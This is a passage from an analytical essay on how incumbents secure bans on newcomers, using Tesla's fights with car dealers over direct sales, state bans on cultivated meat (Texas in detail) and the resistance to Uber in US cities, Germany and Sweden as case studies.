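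The dealers responded that the existing laws applied to every carmaker, but courts in New York and Massachusetts dismissed their lawsuits. In September 2014, the Massachusetts court ruled that the state's law protected dealers only from manufacturers they were affiliated with, and Tesla had no affiliated dealers.

Michigan law prohibited a manufacturer from selling new cars except through "its franchised dealers". Dealers worried that a court might exempt a company without any dealers, such as Tesla. On 1 October 2014, a state senator added an amendment to a bill about titling fees that deleted the word "its". The senator had reportedly received campaign contributions from dealers and was married to an employee of a lobbying firm that represented them. The bill passed with one dissenting vote. Members of both parties later said they hadn't known that the change would affect Tesla. In *Reforming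 Michigan Vehicle Direct Sales Laws* (2021), Crane reports that one legislator had asked about the change and been falsely told that it had nothing to do with direct sales.

The Cato Institute's *Tesla Takes Michigan* quotes another legislator as telling Tesla's representatives, "The Michigan dealers do not want you here." The amendment fits the definition of an incumbent-driven ban much better than the law it amended. The original law addressed a conflict between dealers and their suppliers, whereas the amendment applied to a company that had no contract with the dealers. Someone who checks only why a legislature first passed a law would miss this kind of change.

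### Do the bans protect buyers?

Since the old justification did not cover Tesla, dealers increasingly presented the laws as consumer protection. They mainly argue that competition among dealers selling the same make lowers its price, while a carmaker that owns every store has a monopoly on selling its cars.

Economists reply that the carmaker already controls the price through what it charges dealers. Suppose a car costs $20,000 to make and nothing to sell. The maker would sell 40,000 cars at $60,000 each, and every $1,000 increase in price would lose it 1,000 buyers. If it sells directly, its most profitable price is $60,000, which earns it a profit of $1.6 billion. If it sells through fiercely competing dealers instead, it will charge them $60,000 and they will sell at that price too, so competition among dealers saves buyers nothing.

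If the dealers face little competition, the maker still charges them $60,000, but each dealer adds its own margin and the retail price rises to $80,000. Only 20,000 people buy the car. Economists call this double marginalisation. Dealers could still lower prices if they were better at selling cars than the maker, but then the maker would have a good reason to use them without being forced to.

The dealers' own legal arguments also undermine the claim. In Massachusetts, they argued that Tesla's "inequitable pricing" would harm them. As Crane points out, a competitor's low prices harm a dealer, not its high ones.

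There is less evidence on actual savings. A 2009 US Justice Department paper, relying on an earlier Goldman Sachs study, estimated that direct sales could save $2,225 per car, or 8.6%. The savings would come from matching production to demand, holding less stock, and spending less on dealerships, commissions and shipping. The estimate did not compare prices in states with and without bans, and buyers might not receive all of the savings.

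Dealers also say that they will service cars if the manufacturer goes bankrupt. But Fisker, an electric carmaker, had sold through dealers before it went bankrupt, and many owners still felt stranded until an outside company offered them support for $4,000 a year. The bans have also made servicing harder by preventing Tesla from opening service centres in several states. On safety, dealers argue that they are keener than manufacturers to carry out recalls because they are paid for the repairs. However, federal law makes manufacturers responsible for reporting defects, and the late General Motors recalls that dealers cited as a warning happened under the franchise system.

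Crane's case against the consumer arguments is strong, though Crane supports reform and thanks people at Tesla for conversations that informed the 2015 article. The original case for protecting dealers still partly holds. Volkswagen has American dealers but plans to sell its new Scout trucks directly, and California's dealers are suing over the plan. They have invested in Volkswagen's business and now expect to compete with its subsidiary. A ban limited to manufacturers that already have dealers would address this problem without excluding Tesla.

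### Louisiana, Texas and the present count

Louisiana bars carmakers from selling directly to consumers or doing warranty work on cars they don't own. Tesla sued the dealers' association, several dealers and members of the state's motor vehicle commission, some of whom own dealerships. It accused them of conspiring to use state power against a competitor.

In 2024 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived part of Tesla's case. 600 Camp's *Teslas in Louisiana* (2024) explains that the court found it plausible that commissioners who compete with Tesla could be biased against it. The court also sent Tesla's antitrust claim back to the trial court. Both rulings were preliminary, so Tesla still had to prove its allegations. The court rejected Tesla's separate argument that the ban itself denied it equal protection of the law. Louisiana's regulators asked the Supreme Court to review the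 decision. Marfin's *Justices Pass On La. Regulators' Tesla Sales Ban* (2025) reports that it declined on 23 June 2025, which let the bias and antitrust claims proceed while the ban remained in place.

On 4 September 2026 the Fifth Circuit relied on the equal protection ruling to uphold the Texas ban against a challenge by Lucid, another electric carmaker without dealers. Two of the three judges said they were following precedent despite doubts. One of them, Higginbotham (2026), wrote the court's opinion in *Lucid Group USA v. Johnston* and a separate opinion arguing that shielding dealers from rival brands is "naked protectionism" unless it has another valid purpose.

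Roughly 30 states restrict direct car sales in some way, but far fewer keep out every newcomer. The exact count depends on how one treats partial exemptions. Kelley Blue Book's *EV Startups Fighting to Sell Cars Without Dealers* counts 28 states that ban or restrict direct sales. Kelley Blue Book's parent company owns a small stake in Rivian, an electric carmaker that wants the laws changed. *Freedom To Buy*, by the Electrification Coalition, which campaigns for direct sales, lists 19 states that allow electric carmakers to sell directly, which would leave 31 that don't fully allow it. The Fifth Circuit mentions 17 states with provisions similar to Texas's, based on a 2021 survey, and some of those states exempt electric carmakers.

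### What kept the restrictions alive and what weakened them

Dairy producers were numerous at first. More than two-fifths of Americans lived on farms around 1880, but only about 15% did by 1950. As cities grew, more voters bought butter rather than producing it. Car dealers have always been a much smaller group, with about 17,000 dealerships in 2020, but they are well organised and spread across every congressional district, and some are very rich. The ten largest dealer groups had combined revenues of over $80 billion by the time of Crane's 2015 article. Many dealers are no longer the small firms that the laws set out to protect, but the laws have survived. An incumbent group can evidently shrink or consolidate without losing its influence, as long as it keeps members in enough districts.

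Newcomers made progress when they found allies. Margarine makers switched from beef fat and imported coconut oil to American cottonseed and soybean oil, which gave many farmers a reason to oppose the federal tax. Tesla's supporters have included the Sierra Club, the Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Prosperity, a free-market group. Older carmakers have been less reliable allies. They might save money by selling directly too, but General Motors and Ford supported Michigan's 2014 amendment, saying all manufacturers should follow the same rules.

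Shortages also helped margarine. Canada suspended its ban during the First World War, and American butter rationing in the Second World War led many households to try margarine. Those who liked it had reason to resent the tax afterwards. But Canada restored its ban in 1923, so shortages don't always produce lasting change.

Loopholes may have helped the restrictions last, because customers who could get the product with some inconvenience had less reason to campaign for repeal. Margarine buyers could mix in the dye at home. Michigan residents could order a Tesla online or buy one in Ohio. A 2020 settlement let Tesla offer test drives, take orders and deliver cars in Michigan, as long as legal ownership was transferred in another state. Tesla has also opened showrooms on tribal land, where state bans don't apply.

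Many states have reduced the pressure further by negotiating exemptions. New Jersey allowed Tesla four stores, Pennsylvania five and Ohio three. Washington's 2014 exemption covered only manufacturers that already held a dealer licence on 1 January that year, which in practice meant Tesla. Rivian and Lucid could later open showrooms there but not complete a sale. An exemption like this gives the first newcomer much of what it wants and leaves later ones to fight the ban without that company's help. Large AI developers might accept similar terms if states offered them.

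An exemption for one firm can also lead other companies to oppose a restriction. In 2020 Michigan dealers backed a bill that made an exception for Tesla but would have stopped other electric carmakers from using Tesla's settlement. General Motors, Ford and the United Auto Workers union opposed it, chiefly because of the exception. After legislators removed the exception, all three became neutral and the bill passed the House, but the Senate never took it up.

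Washington widened its exemption in March 2026, after Rivian threatened to put direct sales to a public vote. GeekWire's *The Tesla exemption no more* reports that the campaign had received nearly $4.7 million and promised to raise more than $20 million. A referendum is dangerous for a small, organised industry because consumers can vote against a restriction without organising. Musk's unpopularity with liberal car buyers also made special treatment for Tesla harder to defend, according to Spokane Public Radio's *Tesla loses Washington loophole as Rivian, Lucid score direct deals* (2026).

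The dealers negotiated a bill and then testified for it. It passed the House 84 to 9 and the Senate 47 to 2. It covers companies that make only electric cars, have no franchised dealers and had at least 300 vehicles registered in the state before 2026. The bill's sponsor, Marko Liias, said only Rivian and Lucid qualified besides Tesla. KUOW's *Tesla loses Washington loophole as Rivian, Lucid score direct deals* also quotes Liias as saying that dealers were most worried about being undercut by the manufacturers they already worked with. The dealers accepted direct sales by two small rivals to avoid a ballot measure that might have allowed every manufacturer to sell directly.

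Dealers elsewhere are still trying to restore restrictions on direct sales. A New Jersey bill introduced on 5 October 2026 would repeal the law that lets Tesla and other makers of zero-emission cars sell directly to buyers, and prohibit galleries where carmakers display cars without selling them, according to Amendment's *S4750 New Jersey*.

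## Cultivated meat: what the legislative record says about motive

Margarine and Tesla's cars already had many buyers when states acted against them, but cultivated meat had hardly any when Florida and Alabama banned it in May 2024, less than a year after its first sale in the United States. Six more states have since banned it. Such early bans can't have been a response to lost sales, so the reasons for them are harder to find. Texas is the best place to start because supporters of its ban gave their reasons in documents, hearings and debates, though those reasons didn't always match.

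### A product few people had tasted

To make cultivated meat, a company takes cells from an animal and stores them in a cell bank. It grows some of them in a tank with oxygen and nutrients for two to eight weeks, then harvests them and turns them into food. Wildtype adds a plant-based scaffold to its salmon cells to imitate the texture of fish. The first cultivated burger, in 2013, took two years to develop and cost €250,000, according to The Week's *Decline of the lab-grown meat industry* (2026). *Meat Is Dead*, by the law professor Mortazavi (2026), describes production as still slow and costly, partly because it needs pharmaceutical-grade ingredients.

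The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Department of Agriculture have shared the review since an agreement in March 2019. The FDA oversees the cells until harvest. For livestock and poultry, the Department of Agriculture then handles inspection and label approval, both of which UPSIDE needed. Wildtype needed only the FDA's review because it sells fish.

The FDA stage is a consultation rather than a formal approval. The company submits its own safety assessment, and if the agency is satisfied, it replies by letter that it has "no questions at this time" about the company's conclusion that the food is as safe as comparable food made in other ways. UPSIDE received its letter in November 2022 and Wildtype in May 2025.

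Very little cultivated meat was on sale when Texas banned it. An Austin sushi restaurant began serving Wildtype's salmon in July 2025, after the governor had signed the ban and less than two months before it took effect. No other restaurant in the state sold cultivated meat, according to the title of The Texas Tribune's *Only one restaurant in Texas sells lab-grown meat. Lawmakers banned it anyway* (2025). By September 2025 the FDA had cleared three chicken products, one salmon and one pork fat, but nobody had clearance to sell cultivated beef in the United States.

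### Eight bans and a ninth in waiting

Florida and Alabama passed permanent bans in 2024, and Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska did the same in 2025. Three other states chose moratoriums. Indiana's runs from July 2025 to June 2027 and Texas's from September 2025 to September 2027, according to Stone, Christopherson and Whitest, in *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*. South Dakota's began on 1 July 2026 and lasts until 30 June 2031. (Oklahoma Farm Report's *Alternative Proteins* (2026) gives 2030, but most accounts agree on five years.)

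Most of these laws forbid making, distributing and selling cultivated meat, but Texas forbids only sales. Penalties differ widely. A first offence in Texas carries up to a year in jail or a $4,000 fine, and the state can also seek civil penalties of up to $25,000 a day. The maximum in South Dakota is 30 days in jail and a $500 fine, according to Green Queen's *South Dakota Becomes Eighth US State to Ban Cultivated Meat* (2026). In Florida it is 60 days and $500.

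South Dakota's five-year moratorium on cultivated meat was a compromise. In February 2026 Governor Larry Rhoden vetoed a bill that would have classed cultivated meat as adulterated food, effectively banning it permanently. He wrote in his veto letter that "you won't catch me eating these products" (*S.D. Governor Signs Lab-Grown Meat Moratorium*, Food and Beverage Litigation and Regulatory Update), but he objected to permanently banning lawful food that federal agencies already regulate. A month later, after talks with producers and legislators, he signed the moratorium. Peltzman's model predicts this kind of partial protection.

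Louisiana has passed a ban that will take effect only if the US Supreme Court rules that such bans are constitutional. In 2026, Mississippi became the first state to ban cultivated dairy products. A federal appeals court has sided with Florida in a dispute over its ban, and that decision should encourage other states to pass similar laws, according to Protein Report's *Florida cell-cultured meat ban survives federal preemption challenge* (2026).

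Labelling laws are much more common than bans. Stone and colleagues counted 21 states with such laws in April 2026, and Oklahoma Farm Report later counted 23. Some forbid companies from calling the product meat, but most allow the word alongside a term such as "lab-grown". Arizona's Democratic governor signed one in June 2026 that legislators had named after a local rancher (Giddens 2026, *Hobbs signs 'Groseta Act'*). Tennessee requires sellers to get a permit, while Utah requires them to notify the state, accept an inspection and pay a fee. A state that wants to inform or protect diners therefore has several options milder than a ban.

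Italy banned the production and sale of cultivated meat in 2023, after a campaign by the farmers' association Coldiretti. No company had permission to sell it anywhere in the European Union at the time. Early bans with farm support therefore also occur outside American state politics.

### The Texas record

Many of the most quoted remarks from Texas come from the complaint by Wildtype and UPSIDE Foods, who had a strong incentive to choose the ones that sounded protectionist. Where a printed original exists, their quotations are accurate but selective. They quote Senator Perry's warning about livestock markets in the statement of intent, but not the next sentence, in which Perry raised labelling, contamination and long-term health. They also quote the state's agriculture commissioner, Sid Miller, calling the ban a "massive win for Texas ranchers, producers, and consumers", but leave out his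 next remark, that Texans had a right to know what was on their plates. The companies transcribed the remarks from the House floor themselves, using official video, so those quotations are slightly less reliable.

Even with the missing sentences restored, the record has a strong protectionist element. In the Texas Department of Agriculture's *Commissioner Miller Praises Texas Legislature for Putting a Fork in Lab-Grown Meat* (2025), Miller also said that "we must safeguard our real, authentic meat industry from synthetic alternatives". Just before the House voted, Representative Gerdes made a similar appeal: "A vote today is in support of our cattle raisers and our meat producers". Gerdes did not mention diners' health, and sponsors usually close with the argument they expect to work best.

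The lobbying evidence also suggests a protectionist motive, although the pattern is odd. The most immediate competition in Texas was for salmon, yet the Texas Senate's witness list shows no fishing or seafood group in favour of the ban. Cattle raisers led the campaign even though they had no cultivated beef to compete with. Olson's theory may explain this, because an established association could act against a distant rival at little extra cost. The Texas & Southwestern Cattle Raisers Association dates from 1877, sells insurance, publishes a magazine and employs special rangers who investigate cattle theft.

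The ban fit its health purpose less well as the bill progressed. Perry's original version covered manufacture, processing, possession and distribution. The final act, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 261*, covers only selling and offering for sale, which created the loophole for free samples. Legislators removed the provisions that would have mattered most if the meat were dangerous and kept the one that matters most to competitors. They may have had a good reason, such as leaving researchers alone.

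Legislators also did little to resolve the uncertainty they cited. Carl Ray Polk Jr., the president of the cattle raisers' association, described the moratorium as a pause until proper checks were in place. A pause makes sense if somebody uses it to find out whether the product is safe, but the act doesn't order a study. When a colleague asked about university research, Perry said Texas shouldn't spend taxpayers' money on a product with no market in the state.

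The ban was also unnecessary for honest labelling. After Florida passed its ban, the journalist Henry reported in Texas Scorecard that Texas already required prominent labels on cultivated meat. Polk reasonably wanted to stop companies from blending cultivated cells into products sold as pure beef, but the state could have done that by enforcing or tightening the labelling law.

Exemptions are less informative here because no Texas company sold cultivated meat, so legislators had no local seller to exempt. They left plant-based burgers on sale, although these also compete with beef. This is some evidence against a purely protectionist motive. However, plant-based burgers already had customers and manufacturers when the bill passed, so banning them would have met more resistance.

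### Health, culture, party and distrust

Some legislators may have sincerely worried about health. Companies supply the evidence that the FDA reviews, and people have been eating cultivated meat for only a few years. The Texas & Southwestern Cattle Raisers Association objected in *TSCRA applauds bipartisan passage of SB 261* (2025) that no long-term health studies existed. Someone cautious about new foods could support a temporary ban for that reason alone.

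But the state's own health department offered no support for this view. At an April 2025 hearing on the House version of the bill, a legislator asked a department official whether the product posed any public health risk. "Personally, I don't have any information on that," the official replied. Representative John Bucy then wondered aloud why the public health committee was considering the bill. In its later analysis of the Senate bill, the committee attributed the claims about microplastics to what the bill's sponsor had told members. Wildtype says that conventional seafood, which Texas hasn't banned, often contains microplastics too.

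In *Meat Is Dead*, Mortazavi instead argues that economic protectionism is the main motive for the state bans but that cultural anxiety also matters. People associate meat with God and nature, tradition and class, and masculinity and strength, so growing it in a tank may seem to threaten more than ranchers' incomes. This helps explain language that would be strange in an ordinary trade dispute. Miller said that Texans' food had "better come from a pasture, not a lab", and Gerdes called agriculture a backbone of the "Texas way of life".

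The cultural explanation is plausible, but it is hard to separate from the economic one because ranching is both a business and an identity. A legislator might want to protect ranchers' incomes to preserve ranching as a way of life, which would still be a protectionist motive. Culture better explains why people with no cattle joined the campaign, including members of the conservative group Texas Eagle Forum, but it is worse at explaining the details of the law. People who thought cultivated meat was an offence against nature would presumably want a permanent ban that covered free samples.

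Scientists who spoke to The Texas Tribune thought the motive was political. Paul Mozdziak, a professor who has taught cell culture since 1992, called the ban "pure politics". Kate Krueger, a cell biologist, thought it was more of a statement than a law with lasting effects. Such a statement carries little political risk when so few voters would miss the product. The state's budget office also expected no significant cost from enforcing the bill, according to Texas Policy Research, a group that opposed it on grounds of individual liberty.

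Party clearly matters, since all eight states had Republican governors when they passed their bans, but it isn't a complete explanation. The Texas House passed its bill by 99 votes to 36 when it had only 88 Republicans, so at least 11 Democrats must have voted for it. Neither a state's party nor the size of its cattle herd reliably predicts a ban. Kansas and Oklahoma have Republican legislatures and far more cattle than Florida or Alabama, yet both have only labelling laws.

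Distrust of elites is stronger in the politicians' public statements than in the formal documents. Gerdes wrote on social media of fighting "the global elite's plan to force the world to eat fake meat". Governor Ron DeSantis had used almost the same words when he signed Florida's ban, and had also promised to "save our beef". *Fake Meat, Real Trouble* (Miller, 2026) called the companies' lawsuit a power grab by billionaires such as Bill Gates, who has invested in the industry.

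A simple fear of competition doesn't easily explain Miller's position. In the same editorial, Miller claimed both that cultivated meat companies couldn't win over consumers and that ranchers needed defending from "unfair competition". Before the Texas ban, Henry had quoted Miller as saying that the public wasn't interested in the product and "we might as well just move on". If Miller was right about consumers, ranchers had little to fear from an open market, and the ban was more useful for showing whose side politicians were on than for protecting ranchers.

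These explanations are compatible. Cultural and health concerns gave the cattle raisers sincere allies, and distrust of elites made the ban attractive to politicians. But the Texas bill's sponsor and its only supporting witnesses in the Senate spoke for ranchers, and legislators narrowed the bill in a way that weakened its health purpose. Protecting ranchers from competition was probably a main motive in Texas, even though they faced hardly any yet. The evidence for the other seven states is thinner, and the mix of motives may have differed in each.

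### Why ranchers and meat companies disagreed

The conventional meat industry was divided over the bans. The Meat Institute, a national trade association for meat packers and processors, opposed Florida's ban, and the National Cattlemen's Beef Association also opposed banning cultivated meat. Neither group appears on the Texas Senate's witness list. Scott-Reid (2025) reports in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading, but Some Ranchers Are Speaking Out* that individual ranchers have objected too.

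Tyson, Cargill and JBS, three of the four companies that slaughter most American beef cattle, all invested in cultivated meat, according to Mortazavi. This suggests that the meat industry did not act as a single incumbent, since its biggest members funded a rival that other members wanted to ban.

The cattle raisers' testimony suggests why. At the April hearing, a legislator asked why an industry with such a good product feared a little competition. The association's witness called it a "big, big issue" that a packer might one day stretch its ground beef with cultivated cells and then tell a rancher it would "pay you less for your cattle" because it could make another 20% itself.

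Packers could use cultivated cells as an ingredient, but the cells are a substitute for the only thing ranchers sell. The tyre industry divided in a similar way over the tariff on Chinese tyres. The split also makes distrust of large corporations hard to tell apart from economic self-interest, because the companies that might replace cattle with cells also set the price of cattle.

Polk denied that the association opposed competition, noting that beef already competes with poultry, fish and plant-based protein. He also called the ban "a preemptive position for us". Both statements could be sincere, since ranchers may accept rivals they know but fear a product that could give packers more power over them. That fear is more specific than a general dislike of new technology, and a rule on blending might have addressed much of it.

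### How much the bans hurt the industry

Funding for cultivated meat began to weaken before Florida passed the first ban, so the bans did not start the industry's decline. Flynn (2026) reports in *Sunday Edition* that cultivated meat and seafood companies attracted more than $2.5 billion from 2021 to 2023, but by August 2025 funding had been slowing for about two years. The Week attributes the collapse in investment to high costs, slow regulation, sceptical consumers and the difficulty of moving from laboratory to industrial production.

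The bans have probably made recovery harder. Before the Texas ban took effect, UPSIDE was talking to a supermarket chain in the state, and Wildtype had made six sales trips to Austin. The companies argue that they need large sales to bring down their costs, and that national distributors are reluctant to deal with a product that is illegal in several states. They have an incentive to emphasise such losses, because they had to show that the ban injured them to be able to sue, but the reasoning is sound. Texas has so many consumers that it matters more to a company trying to grow than the company's current sales there would suggest.

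The bans may affect investors more than sales. Katie Kam, who founded the only cultivated meat start-up based in Texas, had nothing on the market for the state to ban. She still feared that already hesitant investors would avoid a business whose product might be illegal by the time it was ready. This deterrent is difficult to measure because investors had many other reasons to stay away.

Temporary bans on cultivated meat could expire without having blocked many sales if the product takes long enough to arrive. *Lab-grown meat could still be a long way from widespread availability* (O'Brien, 2026) raises this possibility for South Dakota's ban, which has more than four years left. Texas legislators can renew their state's ban when they meet in 2027, and they may find that easy while so few Texans have tried the product.

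## Ride-hailing: comparing cities and states

Uber and Lyft, whose apps connect passengers with nearby drivers, often had thousands of customers in a city before officials decided what to do about them, whereas cultivated meat had almost none when states banned it. Many American cities treated the service as illegal, but most of that resistance ended within a few years, while Germany kept its ban on unlicensed drivers. Because Uber offered much the same product in hundreds of places, we can compare them to see why resistance lasted in some and not in others.

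### What the taxi rules protected

Most large American cities limited the number of taxis by issuing a fixed number of permits, often called medallions. They also set fares and checked drivers, vehicles and insurance. Paik, Kang and Seamans (2019), in *Entrepreneurship, innovation, and political competition*, list the aims of these rules, including safety, less congestion and pollution, and protection against overcharging.

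Some of the rules served those aims better than others. Checking a driver's criminal record is obviously connected to passengers' safety. Set fares protect people who hail a cab in the street and can't compare prices, though they are less useful when an app can quote a price in advance. The cap on the number of cabs is the hardest to justify, because although it may have reduced congestion a little, it didn't apply to private cars.

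The cap also made permits valuable. Thelen's *Regulating Uber* (2018) puts the price of a New York medallion at about $1.3 million in 2014. A buyer who wanted a 5% return would have needed the medallion to bring in $65,000 a year after all other costs. Nobody would pay that much for a permit that only certified a safe driver and a sound car, so the price roughly measures how much owners gained from the lack of competition.

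Two years later a medallion cost around $250,000. *Taxi Regulation in the Age of Uber* (Wyman, 2017) reports that by November 2015 some owners were calling the resale market "frozen" in court papers. Not all of the losers were rich investors, since working drivers had also wanted medallions. Many people who bought them at the city's last auctions soon regretted it. Like the car dealers who had invested in a brand, these buyers had a reasonable complaint, because the city had sold them protection and then failed to provide it. The city could have compensated them without keeping Uber out.

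### Launch first, bargain later

Uber started in San Francisco in 2010 with luxury cars. It grew much faster after introducing UberX, which lets people without a commercial licence drive passengers in their own cars. According to Paik and colleagues, a launch team typically spent about eight weeks setting up in a city and didn't ask the local government for permission. About 90% of UberX's American launches up to the end of 2015 took place in the two years from the summer of 2013.

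In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship*, Pollman and Barry (2017) use the title phrase to mean entering a business when changing the law is a significant part of the plan. Such a company first exploits a legal grey area or breaks the law. It then tries to become "too big to ban", often by selling at a loss, and asks its users to put pressure on any official who objects.

An earlier version (2016) of Barry and Pollman's *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* describes what happened when Virginia ordered Uber to stop operating. Uber sent its users the contact details of the official responsible, who received hundreds of angry emails. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transportation secretary had told the agency to leave Uber's drivers alone.

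In 2015 Uber used a similar tactic against New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, who wanted to limit the number of ride-hailing cars. It added a "de Blasio" option to its app that showed a 25-minute wait and directed users to a petition. City hall received over 20,000 emails in five days and dropped the plan, but New York did impose a cap in 2018. Olson's theory implies that few passengers would have organised such a campaign themselves. Uber had enough at stake to organise it for them, and it made taking part nearly effortless.

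Uber also made bans hard to enforce. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018), a report for the National Employment Law Project and another workers' advocacy group, describes how Philadelphia's parking authority ordered rides through the app and impounded the cars that arrived. Uber promised to pay the drivers' fines and blocked ride requests from people linked to the authority. Ten months later, Uber had more than 12,000 drivers in the city, though its service there was still illegal.

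### Which cities resisted

Paik and colleagues examined 174 American cities that UberX entered between 2011 and 2015, and found that 62 banned it soon after it arrived. They expected mayors who were hard to replace to favour taxi companies over passengers, and used the number of terms a mayor had won as a measure of weak political competition. In an otherwise average city, each extra term raised the probability of a ban by about 4.4 percentage points. The effect was smaller in cities with larger populations. They controlled for crime, unemployment, the size of the taxi industry and other factors, but cities that keep re-electing the same mayor may still differ in other ways.

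In the same data, bans were more likely in cities where the average taxi company had higher revenue. With that average held constant, cities whose taxi industry had higher total revenue were less likely to impose a ban. This pattern is consistent with Olson's theory that a few large firms lobby more effectively than many small ones, although Paik and colleagues included these figures only as controls, not to test the theory.

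The paper's definition of a ban includes cases where a ride-hailing company left a city after calling its new rules too onerous, so a company could turn a strict rule into a "ban" by leaving. Some of the 62 city governments may therefore have wanted safer ride-hailing rather than none.

Another study, summarised by its author in *We Break It, You Buy It* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2022), found that almost half of the largest American cities failed to act against Uber's illegal entry. Cities responded more strongly where drivers protested, existing laws were stricter or Uber arrived later. Paik and colleagues' data suggest the opposite about timing, with more bans in cities that Uber entered early, so we can't say whether advance warning helped cities resist.

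*Patterns of Local Policy Disruption* (Spicer, Eidelman and Zwick, 2019) reviewed ten North American cities and attributed the outcomes to whether Uber cooperated with or confronted the local government, and whether officials thought Uber would complement or harm the existing market. These factors may be hard to separate, because Uber had more reason to confront officials who already saw it as harmful.

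Officials who wanted to let Uber in could change their rules, reinterpret the existing ones or let a different body decide, according to *Enabling disruptive innovations* (Occhiuto, 2022). The paper drew on 142 interviews about New York, Chicago and San Francisco between 2010 and 2014.

Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, studied US city governments, state legislatures and courts. They found that Uber disregarded the taxi rules and later obtained separate rules of its own, while taxis remained under the old ones. They call this "challenger capture" because the newcomer, rather than the incumbent, bent regulation to its own advantage. Uber mobilised passengers and drivers when their interests matched its own. Drivers who wanted better terms from Uber had to rely mainly on the courts, where they had not succeeded by the time the study appeared.

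### Why Germany's ban held

Thelen compared the United States, Germany and Sweden using interviews, official documents and 631 newspaper articles about disputes over Uber. In Germany, Uber launched UberPop, its version of UberX, in Berlin in April 2014, and local taxi companies immediately went to court. When Uber expanded to Hamburg in July, it faced an injunction within days. In September a national taxi-hailing service won a nationwide injunction, and a Frankfurt court confirmed the ban in March 2015.

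The speed of this response mattered because a ride-hailing service needs many drivers to keep waiting times short, and many passengers to keep those drivers busy. In Munich, Uber had so few drivers that passengers waited a long time, so the service never became popular enough to attract more drivers. German taxi companies also had national associations that could act across the country at once, so Uber couldn't repeat its American strategy of winning over one city and using it to put pressure on the next.

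Thelen's comparison casts doubt on some simpler explanations. Germany and the United States both regulated taxis strictly before Uber arrived, so strict rules alone can't explain why only Germany shut it out. Good public transport can't explain it either, because Sweden also has it and let Uber stay. Party disagreement is also an unlikely explanation, because the main parties didn't disagree much about Uber in any of the three countries.

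Sweden abolished its limits on taxi numbers in 1990, so its taxi companies had no cap to defend. The main dispute was about tax. Uber handled payments through the Netherlands and passed 80% of each fare to the driver, which left the Swedish tax authorities with no record of what drivers earned. Taxi companies, unions and tax officials all wanted this to change. Uber withdrew UberPop in 2016 but continued to operate with licensed drivers, and a government commission proposed equipment that would report fares to the authorities. Such equipment was a much better remedy for unpaid tax than a ban would have been.

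Three countries are too few to prove that early enforcement was decisive. Germany's national taxi associations might have defeated Uber even if it had already won many customers. Still, the shortage of drivers in Munich shows directly how an early ban can stop a company from building a user base.

### Austin votes, and Texas overrules it

Uber and Lyft began operating illegally in Austin in the first half of 2014. The city council soon passed a temporary ordinance that let them continue while it worked out permanent rules. In December 2015 it decided to require their drivers to get fingerprint background checks, as taxi drivers already did.

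The fingerprinting requirement applied to both industries but was a bigger problem for the newcomers because they depended on recruiting drivers quickly. Uber told Paik and colleagues that its own checks took two to four days, while fingerprint results could take four to eight weeks after an appointment with the police. But Uber's checks left out some criminal records more than seven years old. The companies' supporters said that fingerprinting discriminated against people of colour and would leave too few drivers to meet demand.

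By Sykes's standard, the extra burden on newcomers would be protectionist only if passengers' safety didn't require it. It was uncertain whether safety did, but the rule was clearly not a ban. Quartz's *Uber and Lyft have finally lost a game of political hardball* noted that Uber had operated in Houston for over a year and a half under a fingerprint requirement. Lyft had left Houston rather than comply.

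The companies' supporters collected more than 25,000 valid signatures for a weaker ordinance, which forced the council to adopt it or hold a public vote. The proposal, Proposition 1, would have ended the fingerprint rule, dropped a requirement for cars to display an emblem and let drivers pick people up in traffic lanes (Texas Tribune, 2016). Uber and Lyft said they would leave if it failed. They spent about $8.7 million on the campaign, while their opponents raised $132,000 from about 500 contributions.

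On 7 May 2016, Austin voters rejected Proposition 1 by 48,673 votes to 38,539. Uber and Lyft had spent more than $220 for every vote in favor. Both stopped operating in the city two days later.

The result suggests that a popular product and a huge budget don't guarantee victory, even in a referendum. But Austin's voters weren't rejecting ride-hailing, since they could reasonably want both the service and the background checks. The mayor said afterwards that the companies were welcome to stay.

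Uber and Lyft then had more success in the state legislature, where Uber employed 26 lobbyists in 2017. Officials from Austin, Dallas, El Paso, Houston and San Antonio opposed a bill to override their cities' rules, but it passed that May. By the highest estimate, the two companies spent about $2.3 million on lobbying in Texas in the first half of 2017, roughly a quarter of what they had spent on the referendum they lost.

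The new law required ride-hailing companies to have a state permit. It removed Austin's fingerprint rule, extra vehicle standards and 12-hour daily driving limit. The Nation reports that cities could no longer impose rules stricter than the state's, which makes the law an example of ceiling preemption. By the end of the month, Uber was preparing for its drivers to return.

### Why the companies preferred state capitals

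By January 2018, 41 states had taken away some or all of their cities' power to regulate ride-hailing, according to Borkholder and colleagues. This count includes states whose laws did so only implicitly. Forty-eight states had passed some law on ride-hailing, but a few of these laws dealt only with insurance.

Ride-hailing companies turned to the states partly because state law largely determines who counts as an employee. Borkholder and colleagues list 25 states that declared or presumed drivers not to be employees, which spared the companies costs such as unemployment insurance. Uber also complained about a "patchwork" of city rules, much as firms seeking federal preemption complain about differences between states. Borkholder and colleagues reply that a company able to adjust its prices every few minutes can cope with local differences. That is a good answer for rules that software can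 follow, but less so for rules that require drivers to visit a police station.

Moving the decision to the state also removed much of the taxi companies' advantage, because they and other local groups, such as disability advocates, knew their city councils well but rarely had similar connections with state legislators. The same move would not have worked as well against car dealers, who are organised at state level and have businesses in every district. Ride-hailing also did not divide the parties as cultivated meat later did. Collier and colleagues found that most state bills won the support of over 70% of legislators from each party, as Thelen notes.

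### Protecting taxis or protecting the public?

Whether cities should have applied the taxi rules to Uber depends on how ride-hailing affected passengers, drivers and other people on the road, whatever the motives behind the rules.

Researchers disagree about how ride-hailing affects traffic deaths. Greenwood and Wattal, whom Paik and colleagues cite, found that fewer people died in alcohol-related crashes in California after UberX arrived. They estimated that nationwide service could save about 500 lives a year. But in *The Cost of Convenience* (2020), Barrios, Hochberg and Yi compared American cities before and after ride-hailing began and found that fatal accidents rose by about 3%. They also found more driving and congestion, which could explain the increase.

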